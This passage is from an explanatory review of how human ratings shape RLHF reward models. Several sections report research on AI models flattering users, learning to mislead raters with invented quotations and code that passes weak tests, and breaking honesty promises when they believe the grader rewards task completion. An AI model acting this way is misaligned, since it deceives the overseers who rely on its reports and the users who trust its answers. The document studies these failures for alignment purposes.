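The claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests depends on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater and theme, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of her scores were picked at random

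A value well below 1 means the rater treats requests on the same theme alike. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so filtering out the less consistent raters makes the verdicts stricter.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, and 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure seems to add the two results together. Removing only the inconsistent raters would change about 11 per cent of verdicts. Most of the requests are borderline, so a small shift in scores can change a verdict.

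A deeper problem with the measure is that requests on the same theme can range from harmless to plainly harmful. A rater who gives 5 to a question about how locks work and 90 to one about picking a house lock without leaving a trace has judged well, but her ratings have a large variance within the theme, while those of a rater who gives both 80 have no variance. The measure may therefore partly penalise people for telling requests apart, which would also help explain why the "consistent" raters look so strict. The greeting and reactor comparisons don't have this flaw and are better evidence that ratings can be unstable.

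A developer can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring. Age, politics, education and a set of psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so the developer can identify the inconsistent ones only by testing raters during the work.

### Objections, and what remains unproved

Inattention surely explains some of the contradictions, including the 47 that one person gave to a reply that merely repeated her own words, but it doesn't explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that the contradictions vary with wording and subject.

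The researchers argue that including a separate error term for every rater and item in a reward model would not solve this problem, because an error term assumes an underlying preference and a non-attitude has none. Wording effects also differ from random error because they can push everyone in the same direction. A sufficiently elaborate model could presumably include the effect of wording, but only if the developer had collected answers under several wordings, as Ghafouri and colleagues ask.

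People do prefer the models that RLHF produces, but averaging over thousands of comparisons removes only the individual errors that point in different directions, not those that point the same way. The app and reactor requests provide an example of each kind.

The basic test adds little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that she doesn't remember her first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater needs about 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate, so the test suits projects where a few people each rate many items. Adding a "can't judge" button costs even less.

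The researchers accept that human ratings may matter less as developers train more on tasks that a program can check, but note that people still decide what counts as safe or acceptable. Their most important concession is that nobody yet knows how much any of this affects finished models. They have not shown that a reward model performs better when it is trained without the inconsistent answers or with less weight on them. Until someone tests this, the case for checking raters' consistency is that it is cheap and that developers would otherwise have to guess how consistent their raters are.

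### What raters reward without meaning to

A perfectly consistent rater can still reward things the developer never asked for. Length is a familiar example, since even the summarising models of 2020 learned to write more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people and reward models preferred replies that were longer or had more structured layout, jargon, vagueness or flattery. The reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, and least on layout. They preferred flattering replies about as often as people did.

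Better instructions for raters may reduce flattery, because raters share the bias toward it. Such instructions would do much less to reduce a bias toward vague answers that arises mostly in the reward model.

People also mistake confidence for accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the models' answers were and found that raters preferred assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their reports of errors. Raters' overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and contradictions. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models also treat confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages a language model to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not the confidence is justified. The paper argues that correcting for one such bias tends to shift the training pressure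 towards another. For example, a developer who penalises length may get shorter but more flattering answers.

Raters do not always favour confidence, because they also follow instructions, such as the one that may have made InstructGPT hedge too much.

Researchers have most closely studied agreement with the user, which they call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each pair of replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The resulting preference model also rewarded truthfulness, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was wrong.

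*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed this finding by examining three datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. If a user says that Paris is in France, a rater who rewards agreement is not teaching the model to flatter.

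People respond favourably to flattery when it is directed at them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts. They rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one designed to be objective. Participants gave the objective assistant lower average scores for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

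Raters' preference for flattery seems to have a limit. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings generally rose as the replies became more supportive, peaked at replies that offered validation with some balance, and fell once the flattery became heavy. Raters can therefore be trusted to mark down a reply that calls the dull novel a masterpiece, but they are less likely to mark down one that agrees a little too readily that the friend "probably isn't ready for criticism". A model trained on their ratings would learn to flatter up to roughly the point where people notice.

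A paid rater has one advantage over a user, which is that she has no personal stake in the conversation. A user who asks whether to lie to a friend about the friend's novel may want to hear that lying is fine, but the rater gains nothing from that answer. Users rating their own conversations are therefore probably more easily swayed by flattery than contractors rating other people's, although both groups reward confidence and polish.

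### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater can see flattery in an answer but may not notice a false statement if the answer is plausible. If she has only three minutes, she can't reward a true statement that takes longer to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this problem worse.

Each model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the story. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

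RLHF made people approve of the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the outputs became barely more correct. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, people were also more likely to be taken in afterwards:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
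| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The raters put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to write.

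For about a year this was the standard example of ordinary RLHF teaching a model to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story off after roughly the first tenth, so about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from the text the model received. The reward model was given none of the story. Neither model could tell a true answer from a false one, so the only thing left to learn was persuasiveness.

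Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story set-ups. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model that could read that much, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or repair the other set-ups. About a third of the problems in the programming task had also been cut short, though this is less damaging.

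*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a response from the original team, who argued that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short. They also wrote that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters can't check a long document in the time they have. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should also be unable to read the story.

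The re-examination doesn't change the finding that the people in the experiment were fooled more often. But the study is poor evidence that RLHF normally makes models misleading, and better evidence of what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its rater can't recognise one. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

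### Learning what the grader wants

A model could exploit such blind spots more systematically if it learned to predict what would score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. The grader in that run was automated, but a language model could treat a reward model built from contractors' ratings in the same way.

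A model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that optimises for doing the job will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents containing opposite information. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

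A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and this dependence had grown during training. The trend was similar across a set of coding tests, though its strength varied. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on an open model deliberately trained to cheat, its behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

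The percentages don't describe released models, which go through safety training that these versions lacked. But they do suggest a limit to what better ratings can achieve. If raters reliably punish the lies they can detect, a model that optimizes for honesty and a model that optimizes for its score will both stop telling those lies. Their ratings will look equally good, and the models will differ only on the lies that raters can't detect.

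### Helping the rater see more

One response is to give the rater an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps with fact-checking. They asked people from Prolific to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals working alone with a search engine were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for an AI fact-checker.

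The AI also gave a confidence score. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5 per cent, against 71.3 per cent for a majority of human raters. Sending only those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. This is much like the earlier plan for labelling the 100,000 dilemmas.

The researchers then tried nine ways to help people with the hard sentences. When shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, people tended to go along with the AI, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing two opposed arguments, as in a short debate, made little difference. The only version that clearly raised accuracy showed search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's opinion. With this help and several raters voting on each hard sentence, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent.

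The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals working alone had improved to 82.7 per cent accuracy. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only on new raters may keep paying for it after it has stopped helping.

AI-written critiques, which point out possible flaws in an answer, have also had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that these critiques have helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, but that the critic sometimes invents problems. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

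Results from other tasks are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers who checked court filings with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41 per cent before a debate to 58 per cent after it. The researchers recorded each person's beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what people already knew.

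The assistant can be wrong, and raters don't always notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Even when they noticed an error, they often kept their own rating. They changed only about a fifth of their ratings on the items with planted errors, almost the same share as on the items where the AI had been right.

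## How many judgements become one score

An AI assistant may help raters notice a false quotation, but it won't make them agree on whether to tell a friend that her novel is dull. The reward model still has to give each reply a single score, so developers need a way to turn raters' conflicting choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model.

### Fitting the scores

Suppose r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater picks A with probability

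P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by 1, and 88 per cent if A leads by 2.

The developer fits the scores by finding the values that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all comparisons, the same loss used in ETHICS to score how pleasant situations are. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A over B and there are no other replies, the best fit scores A higher than B by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Putting that difference back into the formula gives a 60 per cent chance that a rater chooses A.

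Only the differences between scores matter, and comparisons don't always determine them. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, notes that if raters never compare items from one domain with items from another, the data don't show how the two domains' scores relate.

The formula contains r(A) and r(B) but no term for the rater, so using it means assuming that all raters share one underlying score for each reply and differ only by chance. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describes the raters as making noisy estimates of a common ground truth. This assumption is reasonable when they are checking whether a summary has the right date. But when they are judging a reply that tells a white lie, the same 60 to 40 split could come from 100 people who all lean slightly towards A, or from 60 who would always choose A and 40 who never would. The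 fitted scores are the same in both cases. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's choices a "mythical user".

### The hidden voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what this mythical user prefers. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Another example is whether the rater was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, since Anthropic's early data combined both kinds of comparison.

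"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when a developer pools comparisons over hidden context (factors that affect the judgements but are missing from the data), the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, a voter choosing among three options gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. Equivalently, an option's Borda count measures how often a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

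The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each reply any score. At the best fit, each reply's average win rate according to the formula equals its actual average win rate among raters, so moving its score up or down cannot improve the fit. A reply with a higher average win rate therefore needs a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a version for pairs drawn unevenly, where each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears.

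Suppose raters rank three replies about the novel. Reply A recommends calling it wonderful, Reply B recommends telling the truth kindly, and a new Reply C recommends telling the friend bluntly that she can't write. If 60 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then for every 100 raters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B.

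Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices, with each pair compared equally often, gives the same order:

| Pair | What raters chose | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% chose A | 42% choose A |
| A against C | 60% chose A | 78% choose A |
| B against C | 100% chose B | 82% choose B |

The prediction is wrong for every pair, but the averages are right. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons in both columns, and B wins 70 per cent.

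If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed her mind about A or B and nobody ranked C first. C affects the result because the people who prefer A still give B wins over C.

Many people would say that B deserves to win, since no rater puts it last, while 40 per cent put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring replies that are broadly acceptable over ones with a narrower majority behind them, a respectable aim for a chatbot with a billion users. But the developer never chose this rule. Many developers also first replace the raters' answers on each pair with the majority's answer. That turns the Borda count into a different rule, called Copeland, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so the winner changes from the honest reply to the flattering one.

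Choosing a broadly acceptable option can also leave most people without the one they want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda count favours medium summaries, although long or short ones would give a higher average benefit.

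### Who decides what C is

The language model usually writes the replies that raters compare, so how often it produces each kind of reply affects the result. In the novel example, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the replies. If the model writes three near-identical versions each of A and B for every C, C makes up only a seventh, and A wins again. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but someone has to decide how similar replies must be to count.

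Shirali and colleagues tested how common this sensitivity might be, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then changed how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the winner changed for 136. On a question about how likely people were to consider buying an electric car, the Borda winner was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and those who leaned to neither party. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples, but the figures depend on the model used to estimate preferences, because the survey respondents did not compare answers in pairs.

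Reinforcement learning can then enlarge small differences. In the three-reply example, B's score is only about 0.31 above A's. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, training with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, B becomes about 21 times as likely. The model would then almost always give advice that 60 per cent of raters liked less than the alternative.

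A real reward model must also score every reply with the same parameters, so it doesn't meet the theorem's last condition, and its ranking may differ from Borda's. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, and the Borda count ranks them in that order. Micha reports that reward models that add up weighted features of a reply can rank two replies in the opposite order to every rater. This can happen because a feature weight that fits many other comparisons may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof constructs such cases but doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

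*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, lists more ordinary reasons for caution. Developers may show raters long or controversial replies more often, and different groups of raters may judge different pairs. No deployed system meets all the conditions of the Borda result, so it is best read as explaining the direction in which pooling shifts scores.

### How much each person cares

Suppose 60 per cent of users would gain 1 unit of benefit from reply A and nothing from reply B, while the other 40 per cent would gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If all users vote for the reply that helps them, A wins by 60 to 40, but the average benefit is 0.6 units for A and 4 for B.

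Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise on applying to American universities, and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves most users a few seconds, but a poorer student may miss her chance of going to university because of it.

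More votes won't solve this. If the 40 per cent had gained 1 unit from B instead of 10, they would have voted the same way, but A would have been the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank replies by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. Carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because the grant's value varies far more between users than the value of general advice.

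The result changes if people choose less reliably when they have less at stake. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, using her benefit from each option as its score. Those who gain 1 from A would choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who gain 10 from B would almost always choose B. A would then get about 44 per cent of the votes and lose, because how consistently raters choose would partly reflect how much they care.

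Choices don't distinguish large gains from even larger ones, because someone who gains 100 from a reply picks it just as reliably as someone who gains 10. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average benefit a method could lose as a result. Suppose that replies are worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best possible average benefit. Ordinary RLHF guarantees less than this, but at least 16 per cent. When training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does, the worst case for RLHF is much worse. These limits are for hypothetical populations chosen to make the methods do badly, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much benefit real users lose.

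A developer could ask raters how strongly they prefer a reply, or use the preference strengths that many rating screens already record. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong her preference is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving the strongest feelings more weight risks catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences. For example, a zealot who would gain 1,000 units of utility from seeing a religious minority insulted would outweigh hundreds of people who mildly object.

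### Reasons to answer dishonestly

Raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it. In the three-reply example, the 60 per cent who favour A lose because they honestly say that B is better than C. If just over a third of them instead say that C is better than B, while still answering honestly about A, B falls below A's 120 points for every 100 raters and A wins.

Asking people how strongly they feel tempts them to exaggerate. Those who would gain 1 from A could report a gain of 10. The average reported benefit would then be 6 for A and 4 for B, until those who prefer B started exaggerating too.

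*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others submit. This is hard to achieve because, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem (covered in Stanford's chapter), any voting rule that can choose among three or more options either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

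Most contractors probably have little reason to try this, because they don't know which other replies are in the data and may never use the finished model. The risk is greater when a developer collects votes from its users or invites the public to help shape a model's values, because an organised group might care a great deal about the result. Gold questions would not catch the group's members, who could answer those questions honestly and lie only on the disputed ones.

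### Knowing who gave each label

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer serving different types of users with a single model should aim for the highest average of the users' scores. Comparisons determine only the differences between a person's scores, so a developer could add 5 to all of one user's scores without contradicting any of her choices. That would raise every reply's average by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But it could change which user looks worst off, so a rule that tries to help the worst-off user has no definite answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of users' scores avoid this problem, and they see no general reason to weight people unequally.

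Averaging still requires raters' scores to be on a common scale. In this model, a rater's scores are further apart if she chooses more consistently, so a decisive rater counts for more in the average than a hesitant one. Judging whether that fairly measures how much each has at stake requires comparing benefits between people. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to that comparison.

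The developer can't find the average from anonymous labels. Suppose raters split evenly between replies A and B. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. One answer from each person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person again can, as in the test of raters' consistency.

Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of labels from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO, a training method that needs no separate reward model. The links reveal how much raters' preferences vary, and the developer needs no other information about the raters. Other researchers give different minimums. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that identifying types of rater takes rankings of at least three replies, whereas Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough. These results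 rest on different assumptions about how people choose.

If a developer has labels from every type of user on every pair, it can aim at the average exactly by using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type prefers A by 1 point and another prefers B by 3. Both sometimes choose against their preference, but the first type does so more often because its preference is weaker. They choose the same reply about 29 per cent of the time, and in 88 per cent of those cases they choose B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly this rate when B leads by 2 points, the difference between 3 and 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method of this direct kind can also learn from the disagreements without losing its guarantee.

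They tested it on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels did so on 93.9 per cent. For models trained with DPO, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. The gains are modest, and each unanimous label took several attempts to obtain. Simulated users who care only about length are also far simpler than people who disagree about honesty.

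### Two studies with real raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the replies. Men rated replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

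These differences carried over into the models. Across seven small and medium-sized models, versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than versions trained on men's. Versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than versions trained on conservatives'. Raters within each group disagreed a great deal, so a model trained on women's ratings does not represent a view that women share.

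How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the gap between keeping every rating and keeping only unanimous ones may come from the amount of data, because the unanimous rule would discard the great majority of the replies. But averaging and taking the majority both leave one label per reply, and averaging did almost as well as keeping everything while taking the majority did much worse. This may be because a majority label hides the objection when one rater in three finds a reply offensive. An AI judge gave the toxicity scores, and lower toxicity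 is only one aim. The study doesn't show that the models trained on every rating represented people's views more fairly.

Ratings and comparisons both assume that some replies are better than others. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead asked which replies were acceptable. Twenty people from different ethnic groups in Malaysia judged AI-written replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of them saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three replies. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people.

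Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner hides other replies that most people accept. When they kept only the most accepted reply to each prompt, the third reply won on just 14 prompts, although a majority had accepted it on 73. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so people in different regions may reasonably give different answers.

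The 79 per cent figure is about what chance would produce. The judges accepted 65 per cent of all the replies they saw, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The study is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but this figure doesn't show that they agreed on which ones. On 44 prompts, replies tied for most accepted, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a model. A reward model could give two acceptable replies similar scores, and one would be lost only later, if training pushed the language model hard towards the reply with the slightly higher score.

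### Alternatives to a pooled score

Each of the main alternatives keeps something that pooling loses, at a price:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | Comparisons, plus some absolute judgements | Knowledge of who disagrees |
| Group-aware objective | Each rater's group and a common scale | Some average benefit, and differences within groups |
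| Personal reward models | Several labels from each known person | One answer for everybody |
| Nash learning | Comparisons between competing replies | A score for each reply, and most information about intensity |

A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of scores. One version, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns an average and a spread. A wide spread suggests that raters disagree or were answering different questions. Siththaranjan's team trained such models on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25 per cent of the time. A distributional model that judged each reply by the bottom of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

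That makes sense for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, but less so for a frank answer about religion, which might also divide raters. The spread is also hard to measure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine their size. The paper's solution is to collect judgements of whether a reply meets each of two fixed standards, which means asking raters to do more than choose between replies.

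Developers can use group-aware objectives to try to ensure that no group is badly served. One version, max-min, trains the model to raise the score of whichever group is worst served. This would help the students who need the Pell Grant if the developer knew which raters came from poor families. But which group counts as worst served depends on where each group's scale starts. The developer can't learn that from comparisons, so would need absolute ratings here as well. Raising the score of a small group with unusual tastes could also lower everyone else's.

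Even a developer that prefers the average should check the groups separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still match the overall rate of 50 per cent. Dividing raters into smaller groups exposes such errors but makes the estimate for each group less certain.

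With personal reward models, the developer doesn't have to choose groups in advance. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small number of basic scores from many identified raters, then represents each person as a weighted mixture of them. One basic score might happen to reflect honesty and another warmth. The developer then needs only a few comparisons to find a new person's weights. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging personal models into one for everyone, which also makes use of labels on which people disagree. Their version needs extra training and storage for each type of user.

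A personal model can give one user the kind lie and another the kind truth, but it doesn't help with requests like the one about picking a house lock, where someone other than the user is at risk. Predicting what one person wants is also not evidence that a system represents the disagreements in a population, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

Nash learning doesn't use scores, but trains a model whose replies would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model. In the three-reply example, the ideal result always recommends calling the novel wonderful, because A wins a majority against both B and C. The kind truth is never recommended, although nobody ranks it last. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the ideal result is a mixture of the three. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee of average benefit, which is the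 39 per cent in the earlier example. But if people always vote for what helps them, it would still choose an option that gives 60 per cent of people a gain of 1 over one that gives the other 40 per cent a gain of 10.

Most published datasets can't be used with methods that need to know who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few that keep each rater's answers. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without saying who gave them, and in PRISM no two people rated the same item. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowdworkers and two experts judging each of its 10,461 comparisons. The crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual items but produced the same ranking of the six models, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the disagreement. Storing an anonymous ID for each rater costs almost nothing during collection, but adding it later may mean paying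 for the labels again.

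## Whether averaged preferences can form a human utility function

Even a developer that stores every rater's ID usually assumes that each rater has a set of scores to discover. On that assumption, RLHF can look like the start of a much larger project. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. If contractors' labels could reveal humanity's utility function, a developer could in principle give it to an AI system of any ability and let the system maximise it. The hopeful argument goes like this:

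1. Each person has a utility function.
2. Her labels reveal it, with some random error.
3. Over enough labels and enough people, the errors cancel out.
4. The average is therefore humanity's utility function.

Few researchers would defend the argument in this simple form. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most alignment work relies on something like it, explicitly or not.

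### What a utility function requires

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey four axioms. The axioms apply to certain outcomes and to gambles among outcomes:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
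- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in its place.

The proof also shows how to measure utility. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between the two that is exactly as good as that outcome. For the friend with the dull novel, the best outcome might be that she revises it and finds an agent, and the worst that every agent rejects it and the friendship ends. If a contractor thinks a week of hurt feelings is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that week has a utility of 0.7.

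Contractors judge finished replies and almost never judge gambles. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raises the average of the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from choices between gambles. Suppose three pieces of advice score 0, 1 and 3. A model that gives the worst and the best equally often averages 1.5, so training would favour it over a model that always gives the middle one, even though no rater has said that she would take that gamble.

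Preferences can also break the axioms. A contractor comparing the three earlier replies two at a time might pick calling the novel wonderful (A) over telling the truth kindly (B) because her friend is nervous. She might then pick B over the blunt truth (C) because B is more tactful, and C over A because C is honest and A is not. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

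The usual argument that circular preferences are irrational is that a trader could exploit them. If a person with such preferences started with A and would pay a penny for each improvement, she would swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with A again, three pence poorer. Sceptics reply that she considered every swap an improvement. Her loss shows that her preferences conflict, but not which ones she should give up.

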